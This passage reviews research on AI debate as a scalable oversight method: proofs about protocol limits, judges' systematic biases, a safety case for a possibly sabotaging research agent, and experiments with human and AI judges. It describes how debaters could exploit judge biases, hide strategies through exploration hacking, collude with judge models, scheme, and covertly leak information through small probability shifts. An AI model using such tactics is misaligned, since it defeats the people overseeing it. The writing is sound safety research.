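Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker who sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice without limit, and can put m questions to the oracle representing human judgement. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every claim in the tree. However the checker chooses which leaves to ask about, there is some critical set of leaves that he has probability at most m/ρ^d of touching. If the errors are in that set, he will usually get the same answers as he would for a true claim.

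To be right 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the checker therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and a depth of three, that is 52. The new protocol used 147 debates for a similar level of confidence, about three times this minimum. The limit applies to each claim separately and depends on the least sensitive argument available for that claim.

The limit counts Bob's questions to the oracle as well as the judge's, so a protocol could still save people's time. As Li and colleagues note, doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with one question to a person, but Bob would have to work through all q^d leaves first.

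The proof assumes that each leaf contains a different question and that the answer to one gives no information about the answer to another. But human judgements are related, so someone who has seen how people judged 50 studies can often guess how they would judge the next one. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how the judge's answers are related. Proofs with a single prover get much of their power from examining how a computation works instead of treating it as a black box. The equivalent here would be to read the "code" behind human judgement, which they consider implausible. They also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

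### The consequence for strict deduction

For deductive arguments, the method may save nothing over reading the whole argument. This follows from the definition of sensitivity, although neither paper states it in this form. Suppose a conclusion needs all of its q sub-claims and Alice asserts every one. Each sub-claim is then a critical set on its own and has a weight of 1, so ρ = q. If every level of the tree works this way, ρ^d equals q^d, which is the number of leaves in the whole argument.

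Arranging the argument differently doesn't help. A deduction with 1,000 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,000 if it has a single level. If it has three levels with a sensitivity of 10 each, these multiply to 1,000 again. Repeated random debates are worse than reading all 1,000 leaves, because Bob may land on the same leaf more than once. He would need about 2,300 debates for a 90% chance of reaching a single false leaf among the 1,000.

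In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes came to a similar conclusion about the 2025 version of stability. She wrote that any argument in which errors can accumulate "is out", including a proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The corrected definition allows such an argument if the limit on ρ is high enough, but then the number of debates needed is as large as the argument itself.

The halving protocol handles a program with a million steps, even though a program is as fragile as a proof. At each halving, both halves must be correct, so ρ is 2, and twenty levels give 2^20, or about a million. If Bob chose halves at random, he would find the one faulty payment about once in a million debates. He finds it every time because he has rerun the program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate also depends on an honest debater who can simulate the computation. In both cases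 the judge avoids nearly all the work, but Bob does about as much as the computation required.

Debate can handle a long chain of strict reasoning if Bob has the resources to check the steps, or can recognise a bad one in another way. Barnes mentions debaters who understand a field well enough to see quickly whether a proposed lemma is true. They can choose the right branch even in a very large tree. But in her example about the factors of a huge number, neither debater has any way to choose. She hopes for a protocol that can distinguish these cases. The two protocols described here aren't designed to do this.

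The same definition makes it much easier to attack a chain than to defend one. If Alice claims that a deduction fails at step 412 and that the other steps are sound, only her claim about step 412 is critical, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob can challenge that claim directly. Similarly, one example is enough to support a claim that a program contains a security flaw, while a claim that it contains none requires every part of the program to be sound.

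### Rejecting fragile arguments

Both papers defend the restriction on the grounds that people should distrust an argument if it depends on many rough judgements and one mistake would overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see how much the overall result changes.

This is reasonable when the steps are rough judgements. A chain of 100 judgements that are each 99% reliable probably contains a mistake, so a judge who rejects it loses only fairly weak evidence, even if Alice is honest. But in mathematics a single step can be practically certain, and a correct proof of 1,000 steps may be excellent evidence. The sensitivity depends only on the rule and on Alice's declarations, so it is the same for both kinds of argument, and a low limit on ρ excludes both.

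The restriction also excludes true claims that hold by a narrow margin. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, Alice can be right about every paper and still lose. However, she needs only one stable argument, so she may be able to defend the claim another way. Some knowledge may have no compact argument behind it at all. Barnes, crediting Christiano, gives the example of a model that has learned to translate a language without being shown any translations.

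Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice can make arguments stable by supporting each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking the majority. They prove a theorem to this effect, with the number of pieces needed growing exponentially with the depth of the tree. But the theorem uses the old definition of stability and requires a ρ of 1/2, which is impossible under the corrected definition. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each supported by nine pieces of evidence, and Alice declares that all 90 are sound. Under the corrected definition, the whole argument has a sensitivity of 18. Bob must check far fewer than 90 pieces, but his work still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

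The evidence must also be independent, which the judge can't establish by checking each piece separately. Three records of school attendance are no better than one if the schools copied them all from the same file. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open how a judge could recognise independence. Irving adds that Alice must know the answers to the sub-claims. Otherwise, she could rewrite almost any problem algebraically to create plenty of supposedly independent evidence that she couldn't vouch for.

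Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't settle this. Barnes argued that prover-estimator debate shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem, because it doesn't solve the examples from the original trials. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both is safe but doesn't distinguish them. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her trials had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

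Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem. They can see the proof, but the judge can't. The dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for such a question.

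## What the proofs assume about the judge

In every debate protocol that has a proof, the debaters reduce a large dispute to a small question, which a judge answers. The proofs treat the judge as an oracle whose answers are either right or subject to random errors that average out when the question is repeated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes scalable oversight as a way of reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. But people can also get an easy question wrong in the same way every time, and repeating the question does not correct that kind of error.

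### One bias can defeat an argument of any length

Take the program that keeps a running balance over 1,048,576 payments. Suppose payment 700,000 is a £50 refund, the only one in the file, and the judge always adds refunds instead of subtracting them. Alice makes the same mistake, so her final balance is £100 too high. Bob has the correct figures and leads the judge to payment 700,000 in 20 rounds. The judge adds £50, gets Alice's figure and rules for her. With a billion payments, the debate would take ten more rounds and end the same way.

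An honest Alice would lose, because if she subtracts the refund, a dishonest Bob can say that her balance is £100 too low and lead the judge to the same payment. The bias therefore destroys both completeness and soundness. Strictly speaking, the theorem still holds, because the debate produces the same wrong answer the judge would have reached by doing all the additions alone, only with less work for the judge.

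If the judge's mistakes were random, they would do much less damage. A judge who gets one addition in a hundred wrong would let Alice win about one debate in a hundred, and repeating the debate would expose her.

In a program, the bias matters only if the file happens to contain a refund, but in an ordinary argument Alice chooses the sub-claims, so she can make sure the judge's weak point comes up. Suppose a judge tends to accept that schools that volunteered for a scheme are comparable with those that didn't. Alice can support her claim about free breakfasts with 999 true leaves and one false leaf that relies on this comparison. Even if Bob finds it at once, the judge will reject his challenge. Alice can use the same kind of false leaf in an argument about any other voluntary scheme.

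A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often its verdicts will be right. A judge might answer 999 out of 1,000 typical questions correctly and still get every debate wrong, if a debater can always steer the debate towards the kind of question the judge gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the mistakes of AI research agents among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

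Random checks don't help either. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a leaf that Alice declared wrongly. But if the judge accepts every such leaf, Bob never wins, however many debates they hold.

### What a jury can correct

An obvious remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury that decides by majority. Whether this works depends on how the jurors' errors are related. The table gives the chance of a correct verdict in four cases.

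| Jurors' errors | One juror | Five jurors | Nine jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is right 80% of the time on every question, independently | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| All are right on the same four-fifths of questions and wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same, but Alice can choose a question from the bad fifth | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The question is misleading, and each is right 40% of the time, independently | 40% | 32% | 27% |

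In an ordinary test of accuracy, a single juror from any of the first three rows would score 80%. On a misleading question, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for random human answers has the same limitation, because it measures what share of people would say yes. If 70% of people make the same mistake, asking millions of people estimates that share very precisely but doesn't correct the mistake.

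The case for juries is stronger when the jurors have different biases. Suppose each juror has an unrelated blind spot that covers 5% of questions. A majority of three jurors will be wrong on about 0.7% of questions, and a majority of nine on about one in 30,000. Alice can still win with one of those questions, but she has to find it and build it into her argument. Real jurors' blind spots overlap more than this, since they have read the same textbooks and find the same kinds of argument persuasive. It would make sense to choose jurors for their different backgrounds as well as their individual accuracy.

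A jury could also require unanimity to accept a claim. With three jurors and the same 5% blind spots, a false claim would then get through on about one question in 8,000. But the jury would also reject about 14% of true claims, because any one juror could block them. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but an honest debater who has to defend ten true claims in a row will succeed only about 21% of the time.

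Juries of AI models are cheap to run, but their members may be too alike. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. A forum version of the paper adds that debate and similar protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. A jury of nine copies of one model is closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

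### Designing the procedure around human error

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates human judgement, H, from the procedure that consults it, M. H takes a question and returns an answer that may vary from one occasion to the next. M puts many questions to H and combines the answers. Running M in full would take too many resources, and debate is meant to get the same result with fewer. The assumption behind debate is therefore that "M(H) is safe", meaning that running the whole procedure with real, fallible people would give a safe answer.

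This means that M, rather than the rules of the debate, has to handle human error. According to the post, M has to query the judges often enough to overcome random noise, and its result must be safe even if the judges make systematic errors. The designers of M can decide how to train the judges, when to consult them, and whether to show them counterarguments. If judges misread refunds, for instance, the designers could train them on refunds or have software do all the arithmetic.

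Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong. In the refund example, Bob could block a direct ruling on payment 700,000. Alice would then have to support her figure in another way, perhaps with claims about who received the £50 and whether money paid out lowers a balance. A judge who adds refunds out of habit may well judge those claims correctly.

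A dishonest Bob can also block questions that the judge would get right, so the protocol would need a rule for which blocks are legitimate, and people would have to apply it reliably. Someone must also estimate how much error remains after blocking. In a comment on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how to choose ε, the post's allowance for error. That is hard to answer for the questions that most need debate, because nobody has correct answers to check the judges against.

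### The safety case sketch

Buhl and colleagues set out how a developer might use debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Their case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours to do what would take a human one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

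The argument has four links, and it fails if any of them does.

| Link | Support in the sketch | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies. | A proof that good enough debaters exist, and signs that more training brings little gain | That ordinary training finds those strategies, and that the models don't avoid some of them on purpose |
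| Debaters who play this way are almost always correct. | A proof about the protocol, and trial debates that test the judges | That the arguments are stable, and that the judges' systematic errors are small enough |
| The error rate stays low once the system is in use. | Debates on the system's actual work, with regular retraining | That retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. | The closed datacentre and the regular resets | That the errors don't form a coordinated plan |

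For the first link, training must reach an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to another strategy. Training may instead stop at a local equilibrium, where small changes bring no improvement but a very different strategy would. The developers would also have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence Alice wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

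The judge matters most in the second link. In training, a model that imitates human judges would decide the debates. Systematic errors can arise because people misjudge reality or because the model mispredicts their judgments. The model might do so deliberately, in collusion with the system being trained. Developers can check human judgments against known answers in mathematics, but good results there may not carry over to fields without known answers. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the systematic error would need to be.

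As a further check on the finished research paper, a version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. If the errors are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five in a row. But if it passes by exploiting a bias that the judges always have, it will pass all five.

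Systematic errors also threaten the last step of the safety argument. The sketch allows for a small share of errors because the system has few ways to affect the world, and because developers retrain it before many errors can accumulate. But a scheming system could take harmful actions only in cases that the judges can't catch. A few such errors could do more damage than many random ones. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety argument from the sketch today, although they hope better techniques will change this. They recommend combining it with independent evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings.

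### Learning from a judge who sometimes errs

Most proofs about debate show that the honest side has a winning strategy when the debaters already know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters can learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. They argue that learning matters more than computing power because an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world than from being able to solve the hardest cases of every problem.

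In the model, each round brings a new yes-or-no question. One of two debaters proposes an answer, they exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge decides whether the exchange proves the answer correct. The debaters know a set of possible judging rules but not which one the judge uses. They see the verdict but never the true answer. The error count is the number of rounds in which the proposed answer is wrong.

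In some cases of this kind, competing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A competing opponent tries to get the proposal rejected even when it is true, whereas a cooperating one raises the relevant objections in good faith so that the verdict will be informative. This is a problem for the first link in the safety case, since competitive training may not find an honest winning strategy even if one exists.

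But the result is a weak argument for making debaters cooperate in practice. It assumes both debaters want to minimise the number of wrong answers, and developers can't reward them for that directly because nobody reveals the true answers. If developers instead rewarded both for agreeing with the judge's verdict, the debaters could gain by exploiting the judge together. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about collusion in 2018.

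Lechner and colleagues also let the judge's verdict be wrong in up to k rounds. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct cases in which the best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but every strategy makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k with a fallible one. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, it can keep its mistakes close to k. Suppose d is 10 and the judge gets 100 out of 10,000 debates wrong. Leaving aside constant factors, an ordinary learner would make 100 mistakes plus a few dozen, or a little over 1%, while the debaters would make around 1,000, or 10%.

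Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training. The new bound doesn't refute this, because it applies to specially constructed cases and allows the errors to fall in the worst possible rounds. It does show that a low rate of misjudged debates doesn't guarantee a low rate of wrong answers. The bound depends on the number of misjudged debates, not their length, so it gives no estimate of the extra harm from longer arguments.

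### What a correct verdict leaves open

A judge who always reaches the right verdict may still be influenced by the debate in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many arguments and can choose among them to pursue a second aim, such as changing what the judge believes about another subject. The debater doesn't have to say anything false, because the selection, order and framing of true claims may be enough.

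The analysis covers the doubly-efficient protocol for random human answers, which draws each answer at random using the probability that Alice states. The hidden subject is a yes-or-no fact unrelated to the question under debate. The analysis measures disclosure as mutual information, which is how much the messages available to the judge reduce uncertainty about that fact.

The protocol has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities because the judge can only estimate the true ones by sampling. When the computation's result is fairly insensitive to such errors (K = 1 in the protocol), the judge accepts Alice's probabilities if they differ from the sampled value by less than 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. If the true probability at every step is 50%, Alice could say 50.1% throughout when the hidden fact is true and 49.9% when it is false, and Bob's challenges would almost always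 fail.

One answer reveals practically nothing about which figure she used. Over 1,000 steps, she would say yes about 501 or 499 times, and someone who guessed the hidden fact from the total would be right about 53% of the time. Over a million steps, the totals would be about 501,000 or 499,000, and the guess would be right about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues prove that, in general, the information disclosed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the bias, until the hidden fact is fully revealed. A deviation too small to matter at any one step can therefore become important in a long argument.

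Holland and colleagues measure the information available to the judge, whether or not the judge notices it or draws the right conclusion from it. A judge who looks up only one disputed step would learn very little this way. The threat is greater if people later read the whole record or use it to train other systems. Their work is also purely mathematical, and they present it as a proof of concept.

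As a partial remedy, they have the cross-examining debater look for discrepancies that persist across a moving window of rounds. This would make Alice's constant 0.1-point shift easier to detect, but it would also give the judge more work. The check limits this strategy but doesn't guarantee that a transcript carries no hidden information. Buhl and colleagues had recognised a related gap in their sketch, where a debate about whether a research paper contains false claims might miss a claim that is true but subtly misleading.

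### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of current approaches to AI alignment, debated scalable oversight with Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is a written record of the 90-minute exchange. Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement, using a hand signal the two had agreed on.

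The best argument on Yudkowsky's side comes from his earlier writing on human feedback, where he argued that human raters make systematic, predictable errors. If so, a system that learns perfectly from their ratings also learns their errors, and better optimisation makes the problem worse. Debate adds an opponent who can point out an error, but a person still has to accept the correction. As systems become more capable, they may also discover human biases that nobody knew to test for, and two debaters trained on the same judges would both learn to use them.

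Irving can answer that oversight doesn't require people to be unbiased. In the terms of his 2025 post, it requires a procedure M that gives a safe result with people as they are. The designers can choose which questions to put to people and train them for those questions. They may be able to find enough questions that people judge well, even if people judge many others badly. The setting can also limit the damage from the remaining mistakes, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which Irving co-authored.

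That sketch covers a system only slightly more capable than people, working in a closed environment where a few errors do little harm. Yudkowsky's claim is about much stronger systems, so he could be right even if the sketch succeeds. Irving's answer depends on whether human judgement has reliable areas large enough to support long arguments, and whether developers can identify those areas before a debater finds the gaps in them. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see the judge's error in the refund example, but there may be nobody to point out a bias that all the available judges share.

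## Experiments with human judges

Proofs about debate assume a level of judge accuracy, so only trials with people can show how accurate human judges are. Experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual design, called sandwiching. A non-expert uses debate to supervise someone better informed, and the experimenters measure how close the non-expert comes to an expert's accuracy. Most trials create the gap in expertise by letting only the debaters read a short story. The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words.

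### Early trials with short arguments

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first of these trials. Fourteen hired writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a story, in up to 500 characters and with one to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

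The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments. They kept the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32 judges and allowed them five minutes per decision. Judges who read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after them. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time at both points. The differences were not statistically significant.

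This was a demanding comparison because a judge who sees the best quotations for both answers already has much of what a debate provides. These judges could also search the story themselves. The trials suggest that short written arguments add little to well-chosen evidence, but didn't test whether two opposed advisers are better than one.

### Verified quotations from a hidden text

Michael and colleagues made that comparison and hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted text that matched the story word for word, so the judge could trust that those quotations were accurate.

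One question from the earlier trials, on what most concerns an alien ship, shows how this ties claims to evidence. The false answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. Its defender quoted the ship's references to its "masters" and suggested that they were bounty hunters. The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. A debater can still misread a quotation or leave out its context, but the opponent can quote the missing lines. No quotation can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters, so the judge has to infer this from the other side's failure to quote a mention of them.

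After each round, the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. The judge lost a few points for each extra round. Judges were ten percentage points more accurate in the 154 debates than in the 96 consultancies, where consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 took the experts' role, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters and was bad at defending wrong answers.

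Debate regained its advantage with better AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model picked the most persuasive. The debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn and 900 in total. A program again marked which quotations were genuine. The 21 judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

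Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges are more accurate when they can ask questions. In one version the human judge could question the debaters after each round, and in another the judge could only read the finished transcript. Accuracy was the same in both, which surprised the researchers. Questions could matter more in a long argument, where the judge may need to point out a step that seems doubtful, but this trial doesn't show whether they would.

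### Finding evidence and following inferences

Hidden-text debates mostly test whether a debater can find the right passage and show it to the judge. Khan and colleagues compared debates with quotations only, arguments only, or both, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with both, and lowest with arguments alone, so adding the debaters' own arguments to the quotations helped the side that was wrong.

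The errors of human judges fit this pattern. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Only one debate was hard for an attentive judge to follow, and only one depended on an answer that the story implied but did not state. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of error was a weak case for the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations.

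These tasks require some inference, since Michael and colleagues left out questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences. But the judge usually has to connect only a few passages. In a long deduction, the judge may see all the evidence while the debaters dispute whether step 412 follows from step 411, and quoting both steps exactly would not settle that dispute.

Judges also ended some debates too early, a mistake that could do more harm in longer debates. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's reply. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

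### Judges with prior beliefs

Judges who have no stake in an unfamiliar science fiction story may have firm views on a public controversy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about, for example, how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds and a chance to ask questions. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite reference sources. A session took about 11 minutes.

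Rahman and colleagues report that debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not significant). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, so the difference came from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by about seven points and raised sceptics' by five.

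Judges with a single adviser, called a consultant, tended to believe it. According to the published breakdown, they ended up right in 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the truth, but in only 37% where it defended a falsehood. The least confident judges were the easiest to mislead, and those who began with the right answer abandoned it 41% of the time after consultancy, compared with 12% after debate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also studied single AI advisers, and found truth and falsehood equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their answers.

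### Debates without a source text

The most recent trial, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected 507 decisions from people who each took part only once. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments. For one question, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, so a debate had at most 600 words. The debaters had no source text to quote, and the researchers told judges not to look anything up, so judges had nothing to check the arguments against.

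Among the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 judges fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than this contrast suggests. The two groups started ten points apart, and a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than tossing a coin. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

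Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other judges about a different claim on the same general topic after the debate. For instance, someone persuaded that supersonic airliners existed in the 1970s should be more likely to believe that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy on the second claim was 58.4%, but the margin of error included 50%, so the result is inconclusive. This is the only one of these trials that tests whether judges can draw a further inference from a debate's conclusion.

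The table compares final accuracy in the four trials that included consultancy.

| Trial | Length of a debate | Support for the debaters' claims | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 2.7 rounds on average | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 rounds, up to 900 words | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 rounds | Citations of reference sources | 70% | 60% |
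| Carro and colleagues | 3 rounds, up to 600 words | None that judges could check | 58% | 49% |

Debate leads by nine or ten points in every trial, but accuracy is much higher where judges could rely on verified quotations. The trials also differ in their questions, judges and debaters, so the table can't show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the quotations. The difference is consistent with Khan and colleagues' warning that, without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

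### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether panels could reduce individual bias, which in theory requires the members to make different mistakes. In one condition, groups of two to four people read a debate, answered separately, and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, and neither change was significant.

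Voting produced better results. The researchers simulated it by sorting existing judgements into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any method.

But weighted voting was right in only two more groups than plain voting, 47 compared with 45. It had also led by two groups before the debate, so debate improved both methods equally.

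The results also can't show whether the judges' errors were independent. In the three conditions that supplied the votes, 58.6% of individual judgements after the debate were right. If three judges with that accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, it would be right 58.6% of the time. The measured majority accuracy of 62.5% is closer to the figure for independent errors, but with only 72 groups it is compatible with either.

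### The contrast with AI judges

The same debates helped AI judges much less. Without any instruction about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before a debate and 78.9% after it, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Accuracy fell for all three small open models, with the largest drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, for Gemma-3-4B.

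The commercial models still did far better than the human judges overall, because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why people gained more from it.

Discussion among AI judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied models, but did not help panels made up of copies of one model. When the researchers required three copies to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. The varied panels also had more varied personas, so the gain may not come from using different models.

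### From hundreds of words to hundreds of steps

None of these judges ruled on an argument of hundreds of steps. If a step takes about 30 words to state, a 600-word debate fits about 20 steps, or ten per side. An argument of 1,000 steps would take 30,000 words. Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple and say that its difficulty comes from specialised content rather than long chains of reasoning.

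Short trials still give a rough idea of how well people might judge a long argument, because under a protocol that narrows the dispute, the judge would see only a short exchange. With verified quotations, judges were wrong in 12% to 16% of debates. If the judge rules only once and errors are random, that rate need not rise with the length of the argument. But a judge with 88% accuracy who had to settle ten points in succession would get them all right only 28% of the time.

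The trials provide less evidence about how well debaters can do their part, because a debater can easily search a short story for the decisive passage. The hidden stories are long compared with the debates about them, but the sentences in a story don't depend on one another as the steps of a proof do.

#### Varying only the length

A direct test would vary only the length of the argument. Experimenters could prepare arguments of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps on one subject, with steps of equal difficulty, and put a single false step in half of them. The same judges would then decide whether each argument was sound, using both debate and consultancy at every length, with the same limit on how much they could read. The experimenters would also record whether each debate reached the false step, so that when a judge accepted a flawed argument, they could tell whether the judge was at fault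 or the debater had failed to find the error.

Such a test would be feasible. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% would take about 250 judgements at each length under each protocol, or 2,500 for five lengths and two protocols. If sessions lasted 11 minutes, as they did for Rahman and colleagues, the judges would need about 460 hours. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand. Preparing the long arguments would probably be harder than finding the judges, since a planted error has to look as plausible as the steps around it.

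None of the trials described here did this, although some varied the length of the exchange. In the two-turn trial by Parrish and colleagues, for example, human judges' accuracy hardly changed when they read the counter-arguments.

Khan and colleagues tested a wider range, from one to six rounds on 400 questions, but with AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same throughout, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Extra rounds did improve consultancy, because consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Debate led ordinary consultancy by nine points on both the easy and the hard questions in their study.

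In all three studies, the debaters had more room to discuss a question of the same size, but the argument supporting the answer did not get longer.

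## Experiments with AI judges, at test time and in training

Training a model through debate can take tens of thousands of verdicts, far more than people could give, so developers would need an AI judge for most of them. Researchers usually have a weaker model judge stronger ones, to imitate people overseeing systems more capable than themselves. Test-time experiments leave the models unchanged and measure how often the judge is right. In training experiments, the debaters also learn from the verdicts, so they may discover the judge's weaknesses.

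### Questions the judge can read in full

In most trials with human judges, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared three tasks of this kind, in which the hidden text was an article, with six in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The nine tasks had 128 questions each and included school mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

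Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But on the six tasks where judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did little or no better with a debate than when they answered the question themselves. On the other three, where the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped, though less than letting the judge read the article. So the opponent mostly undid the harm of one-sided advice. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate added little on the six tasks partly because developers train models to answer questions, and rarely to judge debates.

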